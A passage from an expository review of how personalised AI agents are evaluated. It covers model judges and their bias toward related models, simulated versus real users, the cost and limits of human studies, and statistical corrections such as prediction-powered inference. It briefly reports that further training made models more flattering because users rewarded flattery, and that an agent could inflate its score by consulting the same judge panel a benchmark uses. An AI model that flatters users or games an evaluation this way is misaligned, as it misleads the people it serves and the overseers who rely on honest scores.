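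One offline metric did indicate a problem, as 16 to 28% of the personalised actions conflicted with the user's question, compared with 7 to 11% of the generic ones.

#### What the users said

Five students had already tried an early version with their own papers and questions. They liked about 60% of both the personalised and the generic actions. However, all five preferred the personalised reports to those from the unpersonalised system that MyScholarQA extends. The students had chosen the actions for the personalised reports themselves, so they may have valued choosing the actions as much as the tailoring.

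After the offline test, Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. Each researcher brought five papers and three questions, and thought aloud while reviewing the results. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and parts of reports that they judged. This approval rate doesn't show how much personalisation helped, because it doesn't compare the results with an unpersonalised version.

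One of the authors then read all 1,044 judgements and sorted the complaints into twenty kinds of fault, nine of them common. Three of the common ones show how an output can pass an offline metric and still disappoint its user:

- **Overclaiming.** A profile statement applied to only some of the user's papers. For example, somebody who once ran interviews might read that they favour interviews as a method. The offline metric asked whether the cited papers contradicted the statement, and a paper with interviews in it doesn't.
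- **Narrowness.** An action was so specific that it would have left out things the user wanted. If a specialist in medical images asks a broad question about testing image models, an offer to search only medical papers fits the profile perfectly but spoils the answer. This was the most common complaint about actions, at 43.8%.
- **Vagueness.** The report carried out an action but didn't offer enough detail to be useful. The offline metric asked whether the report had followed the action, so an empty paragraph on the right subject could pass. This accounted for 38.0% of the complaints about reports.

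Balepur and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that all nine common faults were invisible to their offline metrics. One fault was profile statements that are true of almost everyone in the field, such as "You enumerate contributions", and the offline test scored how specific each statement was. Another was reports that ignored part of an action, which the metric for following actions should sometimes catch. But some of the rarer complaints could come only from the user. Participants rejected statements that were true of their papers but didn't matter to them, and turned down actions because they doubted that the system could carry them out.

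#### Whether a judge could have predicted the complaints

Balepur and colleagues tested whether a judge could find these faults when told what to look for. They gave four models the material that the user had seen, along with a definition of the fault and six worked examples, and asked them to predict whether the user had been satisfied. For each output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. None of the models did significantly better on any fault than always answering "satisfied", which would be right two-thirds of the time. Giving them fewer examples or leaving out the definitions didn't help.

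This is a stricter test than it may seem. Suppose a judge flags 80% of the disliked outputs and 40% of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

(0.80 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 3 = 67%

which only equals the baseline, although its flags are twice as common on outputs that users disliked. Such a judge would be useful for deciding which outputs to check by hand. The samples were also small, with some faults having little more than 50 examples. On 60 examples, a judge would need about 47 correct answers (78%) to beat the baseline convincingly in a single test, and the researchers' correction for running many tests raises that bar. The result shows that these judges couldn't replace the users, but not that they had no information about them.

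The users and the judges also answered different questions:

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Which of two lists of actions fits this profile better? | The personalised list, 91 to 95% of the time |
| Five students | Do you like this action? | Yes to about 60% of both kinds |
| 21 researchers | Are you satisfied with this statement, action or part of a report? | Yes to 73% |
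| Four model judges | Would this user be satisfied, given this possible fault? | No better than always answering yes |

The gap between 91% and 60% therefore doesn't measure how much the judge exaggerated. If each student had liked slightly more of the personalised actions than of the generic ones, a judge that always chose the personalised list would have been right every time. The early users also tried a different version of the system from the one in the offline test. The study does show, for one system and 26 people in one academic field, that a judge can correctly identify the more tailored answer while users see little difference in value.

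### Models tailored to people who came back to judge them

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gives a better estimate of what tailoring is worth to users. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt. The third was trained further on everybody's old ratings pooled, and the fourth also learned a separate adjustment for each person.

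People preferred both of the further-trained models to the ordinary model and to the one with a description in its prompt. But the model with individual adjustments did only slightly better than the one trained on pooled ratings, so most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like. Comparison with strangers' records can reveal the same pattern in a benchmark. People's tastes may also have changed in two years, which would make the individual adjustments look less useful than fresh ones would.

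Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in broadly the same order as the real users, so they were a reasonable substitute for a coarse ranking. They were much worse predictors of a particular person's choices than that person's own earlier or repeated judgements would be. They also brought up different subjects from the real users, resembled one another more, and were more easily influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. A designer who wants to know which of four models people prefer might accept these errors, but they are harder to accept in a label meant to record what Ines wants.

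### Simulated and human customers

Several studies have used people instead of the simulated user in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A model normally plays a customer who wants, for instance, to return an order or change a flight. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. People also got angry and demanded to know why the agent couldn't just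 waive a fee, whereas simulators tended to suggest another approach.

In *Lost in Simulation*, the average looks much better and the detail much worse. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The easiest were tasks that a GPT-4o agent had completed in all five runs with a simulated customer, and the hardest were tasks that it had never completed. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design, and with participants in the United States the agent scored 45.2%. The researchers also measured the typical gap at each level:

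calibration error = sum over levels of *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of the human attempts at that level. The error was 15.1 percentage points, three times the difference between the averages, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with 39.0% on those it had completed 60% of the time.

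Some of this error would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people. With five runs per task, a task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time will show no successes about a third of the time. The task would then count as impossible, and later attempts, with people or with simulators, would seem surprisingly good.

The differences between groups of people are harder to explain away. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The overall difference between the dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. A benchmark with a single simulated customer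 would hide this difference, a serious defect in a test of whether an agent can adapt to different users.

#### The trouble with role-players

The people in both τ-bench studies were playing customers, with instructions about what to want, just like the simulators. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of these people had presumably misread or forgotten an instruction. Somebody returning their own shoes might explain the problem badly, but wouldn't forget which shoes they were. The success rates with role-players may therefore underestimate the rates with real customers.

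Role-players can't change their minds about the goal either. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated shopper's willingness to go ahead is set by the test, while a real shopper decides whether to go ahead. It also notes that earlier studies compared simulators with role-players, and so mostly found differences in tone and manner. If Ines sees the delivery fee and decides to bring sandwiches from home, she tells the agent something about her preferences that neither a simulator nor a role-player could.

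#### Comparing simulators with real conversations

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) avoided role-play by starting with conversations that people had held for their own purposes. The researchers took 5,000 programming and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. A model extracted each user's goal, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals with another assistant. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

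On the study's main measure of difference, where zero means that two sets of users behave identically, two sets of real users scored 0.028 for programming, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246 against real users. For writing, the real users scored 0.020 and the closest simulator scored 0.411, even though it had the advantage of training on WildChat. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated users at least 90.9% of the time for every simulator. In programming conversations, Gemini didn't reproduce the terse, commanding manner of many real users, and it added greetings and thanks that those users rarely included.

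Part of the gap may come from the use of different assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a newer Qwen model, and real people might also behave differently with a better assistant. But that can't easily explain why so many simulators resembled one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the difference was below 0.10, much smaller than the difference between any simulator and real users. If an agent gets the same score with three simulated users, the three tests may therefore have been nearly identical.

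### Fidelity to a profile

Benchmark designers usually check their simulated users differently, by testing whether the replies match the profile. In *iPrefBench*, 86 of the simulated user's 89 replies to four agents (96.6%) were grounded in the profile or the hidden details of the task, and answered exactly what the agent had asked. In two of the three failures, the agent had asked an unnecessary question and the simulator had no answer to give, so it improvised. In the third, the simulator correctly gave a date, a party size and a restaurant, but also mentioned the time, which the agent hadn't asked for.

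This check is useful, but it can't show that the replies are lifelike, because the user, Jordan Avery, is fictional and there are no real person's replies to compare them with. The simulator is also told never to volunteer information, which makes it easier to measure whether an agent asks the right questions. But a real person might answer "Which restaurant?" with "The usual, but somewhere quieter if they're full", or might not have decided yet.

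Even a long and accurate profile of a real person doesn't produce a good likeness. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and habits of thought. The model then answered new questions as that person, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and the real participants answered the same questions. These are the average results, with accuracy running from 0 to 1:

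| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy scores are fairly high, but a model with no information about anyone scores almost as well, because many people give similar answers to most questions. The correlation measures whether the model can tell people apart, for instance whether those it expects to share a news article are the ones who would. With the full set of answers, the correlation was higher but still weak.

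Peng and colleagues asked about subjects such as privacy and luxury goods, so the correlation might be higher for a habit that the profile describes directly. If Ines's profile lists her usual lunch, a simulator can repeat it. When an agent offers her something the profile doesn't mention, it is harder for the simulator to decide whether she would like it, and its answer may be a guess even if it is consistent with the profile.

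### What users can't settle

Participants' pay may be the smaller part of what a study with users costs. At $30 to $40 an hour, paying participants for the 21 interviews about MyScholarQA would have cost about $950 to $1,260. The 530 people in *PRISM-X* earned £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. But a researcher also attended every MyScholarQA interview, and somebody then had to read all the judgements. The ratings also apply only to the outputs that people saw. When developers change the agent, they need the users to rate the new outputs, whereas a model judge can score them overnight.

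Privacy limits which agents researchers can test this way. The participants in the MyScholarQA interviews risked little, because they supplied published papers and logged in with new email accounts under assigned names. Testing an agent that operates a phone would require participants to give it access to their messages and bank records. People who agreed to that might have less to hide than most, or care less about privacy, so an agent that suited them might not suit others.

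Users can also be wrong about how well an agent has done. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, role-players rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the automatic check. The researchers take this as evidence that the check misses much of what matters to people, and it sometimes does, for example by rejecting a different but valid solution. But a customer can't see the company's database, and may be satisfied because they wrongly believe the agent has issued a refund. Some of MyScholarQA's users made a similar mistake. The system highlights the parts of a report that carry out each action, and when it highlighted nothing, they assumed that the content was missing, when the system had just failed to highlight it.

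What people like during a study may not be good for them later. Kirk and colleagues found that further training made their models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and that people rewarded both traits in short conversations. A researcher can also approve of a proposed action without knowing whether it will save any time. Balepur and colleagues suggest longer studies for this reason, with measures such as the time users take and the citations they open. Even a considered choice may not last, since the scientists in *DRACULA* did not always make the same choices when they chose again after five months.

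Logs of real behaviour avoid some of these problems, since the people in them weren't trying to please a researcher. But, as with the purchases in *APeB*, a logged choice may reflect habit or a lack of options. Balepur and colleagues add that tests which compare a model's output with what the user produced rest on the assumption that the model can't do better than the user. If Ines has had soup 31 times because nothing else near her office delivers after two o'clock, an agent that finds her a better late lunch will score zero against her log.

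## Tested and proposed corrections

Asking users about every task costs too much for most benchmarks, so researchers have looked for ways to correct model-made tests. Some corrections combine several models or adjust a judge. Others use a limited number of human labels to train a model or correct a score. Most of the experiments involve mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chatbot answers, so applying their results to a personal task such as Ines's lunch requires further argument.

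### Pooling several generators

If a model does better on a test it wrote, one remedy is to have several models write the test together. Yuan and colleagues based a procedure called SILENCER on this idea, with a step for each cause of self-bias they had measured.

Each model lists the kinds of question the test might contain, and every generator works from the combined lists, which broadens the topics. A model picked at random rewords each question to mix the wording. To improve the labels, all the models answer each question and give their reasons, and the model that wrote the question then uses these answers to revise its label. Finally, the researchers merge the tests. A generator contributes more questions if the scores on its own test correlate well with the scores on the merged one. Changing the contributions changes the merged test, so the researchers repeat the calculation until the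 contributions stop changing.

These are the averages for mathematics, language understanding and common-sense reasoning, with the researchers' main method of writing questions:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made tests |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no repairs | 0.104 | 0.71 |
| Repaired topics, wording and labels | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| The same, pooled in equal shares | 0.016 | 0.83 |
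| The same, pooled in weighted shares | 0.007 | 0.86 |

The correlation shows whether models that do well on the generated test also do well on the human one. When the researchers included a second, simpler way of writing questions, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01.

Plain pooling accounts for most of the improvement. The drop in self-bias is partly arithmetic, because a model that wrote a seventh of the questions has an author's advantage on only a seventh of the test, and its rivals have the same advantage on the questions they wrote. The higher correlation with human tests is better evidence, since those tests come from outside the pool. Weighting the shares is worthwhile only with a fairly large pool. It raised the correlation from 0.909 to 0.912 with three generators, and from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven. The full procedure used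 about 30% more tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for).

The labels hardly improved. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 87.7% of them correct before the label step and 89.2% after it, so the number of wrong labels fell by about an eighth. Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels got slightly worse. Pooling seems to work mainly by preventing each model's labelling errors from raising its own score, though most of those errors remain in the test.

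Pooling therefore fails when the models share a mistake. Suppose that seven models label Ines's orders. Six don't account for the delivery addresses and answer "soup", while the seventh accounts for the meeting room and answers "wrap". In the label step, the seventh model receives six explanations of why soup is right, and may well change its answer. If it doesn't, agents that order wraps will do well on its test and badly on the other six. Its scores will then correlate poorly with those on the merged test, so its share will shrink. The procedure uses the merged test as a stand-in for a human one, so it can't distinguish a model that is alone in being right from one that is alone in being wrong. If none of the seven accounts for the addresses, their labels will agree and the procedure won't detect the mistake.

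Trusting the majority is reasonable in mathematics because most of the labels were right to begin with, but it is less so for preferences. The five models that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed with one another much more than with people about which facts matter to a request, and all five picked too many facts. A pooled label from those models would probably include too many as well.

### Adjusting the judge

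Li and colleagues tried five ways of making a judge less partial to its relatives. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, choosing pairs in which one answer had a link to GPT-4. They called the answer that the judge might favour the target, and measured the judge's partiality as follows:

error bias = share of the target's losses that the judge turned into wins − share of the target's wins that the judge turned into losses

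Suppose people preferred the other answer in 100 pairs, but the judge chose the target in 30 of them. In another 100 pairs, people preferred the target, but the judge chose the other answer in 12. The error bias is 30 minus 12, or 18 percentage points, which is about what the researchers found before any correction.

| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouring its own kind | 18.3 |
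| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Shifting all verdicts by one estimated amount | 20.7 |
| Shifting each verdict by an amount estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, made much difference. It estimates the judge's bias in each case from similar comparisons that were set aside. A single shift for every case probably failed because leakage varies so much with the type of question. It is small in mathematics and large in writing.

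The result for paraphrasing is surprising because the same researchers roughly halved leakage for one pair of judges by removing the style or format of the answers. However, the two experiments used different answers and measures, and an ordinary paraphrase may keep much of an answer's tone and layout, which a judge can respond to.

A judge can have a low error bias and still be inaccurate. One that mislabels 30% of the target's losses and 30% of its wins has an error bias of zero. It treats wins and losses equally, but it would be a poor source of labels.

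A designer might instead remove one known preference, such as a judge's liking for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps only if people don't share the preference. The correction helped on a set of questions where length was unrelated to which answer people considered better. On a set of machine-written summaries, people also scored longer ones higher, and the correction made it harder to identify the best summaries. Similarly, removing a judge's reward for remarks like "I know how much you love spicy noodles!" seems sensible because annotators on average didn't care about them, but it would be a mistake for any user who enjoys them.

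Designers can also rescale a judge's scores to match human ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI output. Rescaling brought the judges' average to within 0.003 of the workers' average, but giving every answer the same score, without a judge, did about as well. Matching the average is therefore no evidence that a judge can identify the answers people like. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 rated personalised answers 0.34 points higher on average than the annotators did. Subtracting 0.34 from each of its ratings would correct the average but leave its correlation with the annotators' ratings unchanged.

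### Training on human labels

Some of an untrained model's errors may come from misinterpreting the task, and human examples can correct that misinterpretation. Zhang and colleagues tried using human examples on all three tasks they had given to annotators.

The first correction was to detect unsound facts about a user. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, on the annotators' verdicts. It caught 92.6% of the facts that annotators had flagged, and 59.1% of its flags were right. GPT-5.4, prompted with a description of the common errors, caught 97.3%, but only 46.1% of its flags were right. In a trial with 250 facts, the researchers sent the ones RoBERTa had flagged back to the original model for revision. The share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. This step takes little compute, and developers could use it in an agent as well as in a benchmark.

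The second task was to choose which facts matter to a request. Here the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for agreeing with the annotators' majority. They scored it with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of its selections that people also selected) and recall (the share of people's selections that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

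| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.267 | 0.942 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 0.611 | 0.674 | 0.641 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best untrained model | 0.372 | 0.838 | 0.515 |

Training made the model much more selective, but it also made the model miss a third of the facts that people considered relevant, up from 6% before. Whether this is an improvement depends on which facts it misses. Missing the fact that Ines is creative does no harm when she orders lunch, but missing a nut allergy might. The model's accuracy rose from 53% to 87%, but a model that always answered "irrelevant" would be right about 82% of the time, because the annotators judged only about 18% of the facts relevant.

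The third task was to predict how people would rate a personalised answer. The researchers trained several reward models, which learn to predict the score a person would give. None had a correlation with human ratings much above 0.3, about the same as the better untrained judges. More data might help, since there were only 1,101 ratings to learn from. But the annotators agreed only weakly with one another, which suggests that they had few shared preferences for a model to learn. Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that adapt to each user. These would need each user's own ratings rather than a stranger's.

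In the first two tasks, training brought the models closer to the standards of a few annotators whom the researchers had selected partly for their agreement. The researchers acknowledge that the trained models may not work as well for other people or subjects. If a benchmark used one of these models to make its labels, the labels would be closer to what those annotators thought about Ines, who might disagree with them.

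### Correcting a score with a sample of users' choices

Designers can also leave the teacher's labels as they are and measure how far they distort an agent's score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. It needs a large set of cases with cheap, unreliable labels and a small random sample that also has true ones. For an agent's score, it works like this:

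corrected score = teacher score on the large set − (teacher score on the sample − user score on the sample)

Agent B, the invented agent that repeats most of its teacher's mistakes, scores 0.84 on 1,000 tasks with teacher labels. The researchers then ask real users what they would have chosen on 100 separate tasks from the same source. On these 100 tasks, B scores 0.84 against the teacher's labels and 0.60 against the users' choices, so the teacher's labels inflate its score by 0.24. Subtracting 0.24 from B's score on the 1,000 tasks gives a corrected score of 0.60.

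The standard error, which indicates how far the estimate would typically be from the truth, is

√(variance of the difference / *n* + variance of the teacher-scored points / *N*)

where *n* is the size of the sample and *N* the size of the large set. On each task in the sample, the difference is B's point from the teacher's label minus its point from the user's choice. It is 1 on the 24 tasks where B and the teacher share an error and 0 on the other 76, so its variance is 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.182. The variance of the teacher-scored points is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134. The standard error is then √(0.182/100 + 0.134/1,000), or about 0.044.

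The 100 users' choices alone would have revealed the problem. They also give an estimate of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.049. Adding the thousand teacher labels narrows the 95% interval only slightly, from 0.50–0.70 to 0.51–0.69, about as much as adding 23 more users would have.

Sometimes they make matters worse. Agent C is right on 80% of tasks but scores only 0.58 against the teacher's labels. The same method corrects its score to 0.80 and so puts it back above B. But the teacher's labels and the users' choices give C different points on 26 of the 100 tasks, and the standard error comes to 0.049, compared with 0.040 for the users' choices alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the teacher:

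corrected score = user score on the sample + λ × (teacher score on the large set − teacher score on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the teacher. The best λ is about 0.65 for B and 0.36 for C, which reduces the standard errors to 0.042 and 0.035.

The method makes no assumption about how good the teacher is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, when answers are scored as right or wrong, the original version is correct on average for any sample sizes. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to ranked lists, where people label each item but the score is for the whole list. A benchmark would need this extension if the agent offered Ines five dishes in order of preference.

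The sample has to resemble the rest of the benchmark. If only the most patient users agree to answer, the correction may be wrong for other users. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, and sets a minimum of 15. It also shows that ordinary statistical tests on judges' uncorrected scores find differences that don't exist.

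Correcting a personalised agent's score requires real users, because nobody can say what an invented user such as Jordan Avery would have chosen. Researchers could ask annotators instead, but the corrected score would measure how often the agent does what strangers expect, and strangers often guess wrong, as the annotators did in the study by Dong and colleagues.

#### How many human labels a teacher can save

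Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no cleverer correction will save many more labels. They considered every method that is right on average and relies on a random sample of true scores, where each answer is simply right or wrong. None of these methods can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number, where ρ is the correlation between the points an agent gets from the cheap labels and the points it gets from the true ones. For B, ρ² is about 0.29, so the factor is 1.4. Even with unlimited teacher labels, 100 users' choices would be worth at most 140. For C, the limit is 131.

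The limit never exceeds two if the judge's marks match the true labels on at least 50% of answers, but on no larger a share than the agent's true score. In that case, ρ² can't exceed one half. Agent C meets this condition, since the teacher and the users agree about its answers on 74% of tasks, and it is right on 80%. A benchmark that would need 1,000 users to measure such an agent precisely enough would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

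A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a judge randomly marks 90% of its answers as right. The judge agrees with the human labels on 82% of answers, and its average is exactly correct, but its marks contain no information about which answers are right, so they add nothing to the human labels.

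Savings are usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for a general-knowledge test and for chatbot answers that experts had compared. This factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Earlier studies had rarely gained the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' ratings, so adding those scores to 100 ratings would be equivalent to having at most about 109 ratings.

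Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. Checking whether an agent has followed a written preference is often like this. A judge can see that a wrap isn't messy far more easily than an agent can find one that will arrive by one o'clock. But deciding whether Ines would have liked something else better is as hard as choosing her lunch. Dorner and colleagues also mention judges trained for a particular task and more sophisticated ways of choosing which cases people label. The version of the latter that they tested rarely more than doubled the value of the labels at the frontier.

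#### A separate correction for each agent

To save labels, a researcher might measure the judge's errors on one agent and use the result to correct the scores of all the others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. The usual formula comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

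Sensitivity is the share of an agent's right answers that earn a point, and specificity is the share of its wrong answers that don't. All 60 of B's right answers earn a point, and 16 of its 40 wrong ones don't, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.4. With these figures, the formula corrects B's score of 0.84 to its true accuracy of 0.60. But C, the best agent in the comparison, doesn't share B's errors, so applying B's figures to C's score of 0.58 gives an impossible accuracy of (0.58 − 0.6) / 0.4, or −0.05.

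Real models can produce a similar reversal. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Correcting each model separately with PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval excluded the true difference of 4.8.

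The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, and guessing would give 1. Fiedler recommends publishing both figures for every model and making weaker claims when they are low, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most attractive result.

Separate corrections may take little extra work for some personalised agents. If the true label is the dish a user chose, researchers can use the same 100 choices to score B, C and any later agent without collecting more. If users have to rate what an agent produced, such as a written report, each new agent needs new ratings. This is a good reason to test agents on definite choices where possible.

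Measuring a personalisation gain takes a larger sample than measuring a score. In the invented example, B gains 15 right answers from the user record and loses five, a real gain of ten points. With 100 users' choices, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take around 800 users' choices.

Human labels also go out of date. Dietz points out that developers can build most safeguards into the systems under test, including groups of judges, hidden labels and varied prompts. An agent that consults the same panel of models as the benchmark will score well with that panel. She recommends collecting fresh human judgements on current systems in every round of evaluation, and basing scores on human material that a language model couldn't have guessed. A user's latest choices fit that description well if they haven't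 been published.

### Planted labels and fixed rules

A designer can avoid judges altogether by planting a preference and writing a program to check whether the agent follows it. In Ines's case, the designer would mark every dish on the menu as messy or tidy, plant the rule that she eats nothing messy in meetings, and have the program check the mark on whatever the agent orders. No model judges the order, so preference leakage can't occur, and a teacher can't have misread her history.

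Self-bias can remain after this correction, as it did in *RankJudge*. Fixed rules can also be too rigid, which may be why the experts who rated attempts from *KnowU-Bench* agreed more with a score that combined the rules with a model judge than with the rules alone.

The larger problem is that success with invented users may not carry over to real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a model extracted more unsound facts from real conversations than from synthetic ones. An agent that reads Ines's forty orders perfectly may therefore do worse with a real customer's. Assigning preferences at random, as in *Arbitrary Preference Mapping*, prevents an agent from scoring well by relying on stereotypes, but it makes the users less realistic in another way.

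A sample of real users could show whether a test with planted labels is a useful guide, but it can't correct the test's score the way it corrects B's, because the two sets of tasks come from different populations. Researchers would run a varied group of agents on the planted test and on a smaller set of real users' choices, and check whether the same agents do well on both. Yuan and colleagues did this with generated mathematics questions and a human-made test.

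### A short reporting checklist

Each of these items would expose a fault that experiments have found, and the first four don't require any new human labels.

1. **Name the model in every role.** List the exact version of the generator, the label maker, the judge, the simulated user and any model inside the agent, such as one that selects memories. In *UserProxyBench*, changing only the model that played the user changed an agent's average score considerably.

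2. **Exclude or flag relatives.** This includes models trained on the output of the label maker or judge. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, leakage was largest when a student's teacher was also the judge, but it didn't disappear when the judge was only a relative of the teacher. Models from unrelated companies can share errors too, so excluding relatives doesn't make the rest independent.

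3. **Relabel with a second teacher.** Publish every agent's score and personalisation gain against both sets of labels. Wrong labels were the largest source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured. If an agent's lead disappears with the second teacher, it depended on the first one's labels. If it remains, both teachers may still be making the same mistake.

4. **Publish scores without the user record.** Add scores with another user's record, and with each part of the record removed. On PTBench, a trained model did almost as well without the histories that were supposed to reveal users' preferences.

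5. **Give agreement with users.** Ask a random sample of the users themselves, and report the result for each agent with the sample size and a margin of error. If annotators supplied the answers, say so. An overall agreement rate isn't enough. Dorner and colleagues show that, with agreement of 95% for every agent, a ranking is only certain to be right about agents whose true scores differ by more than ten percentage points.
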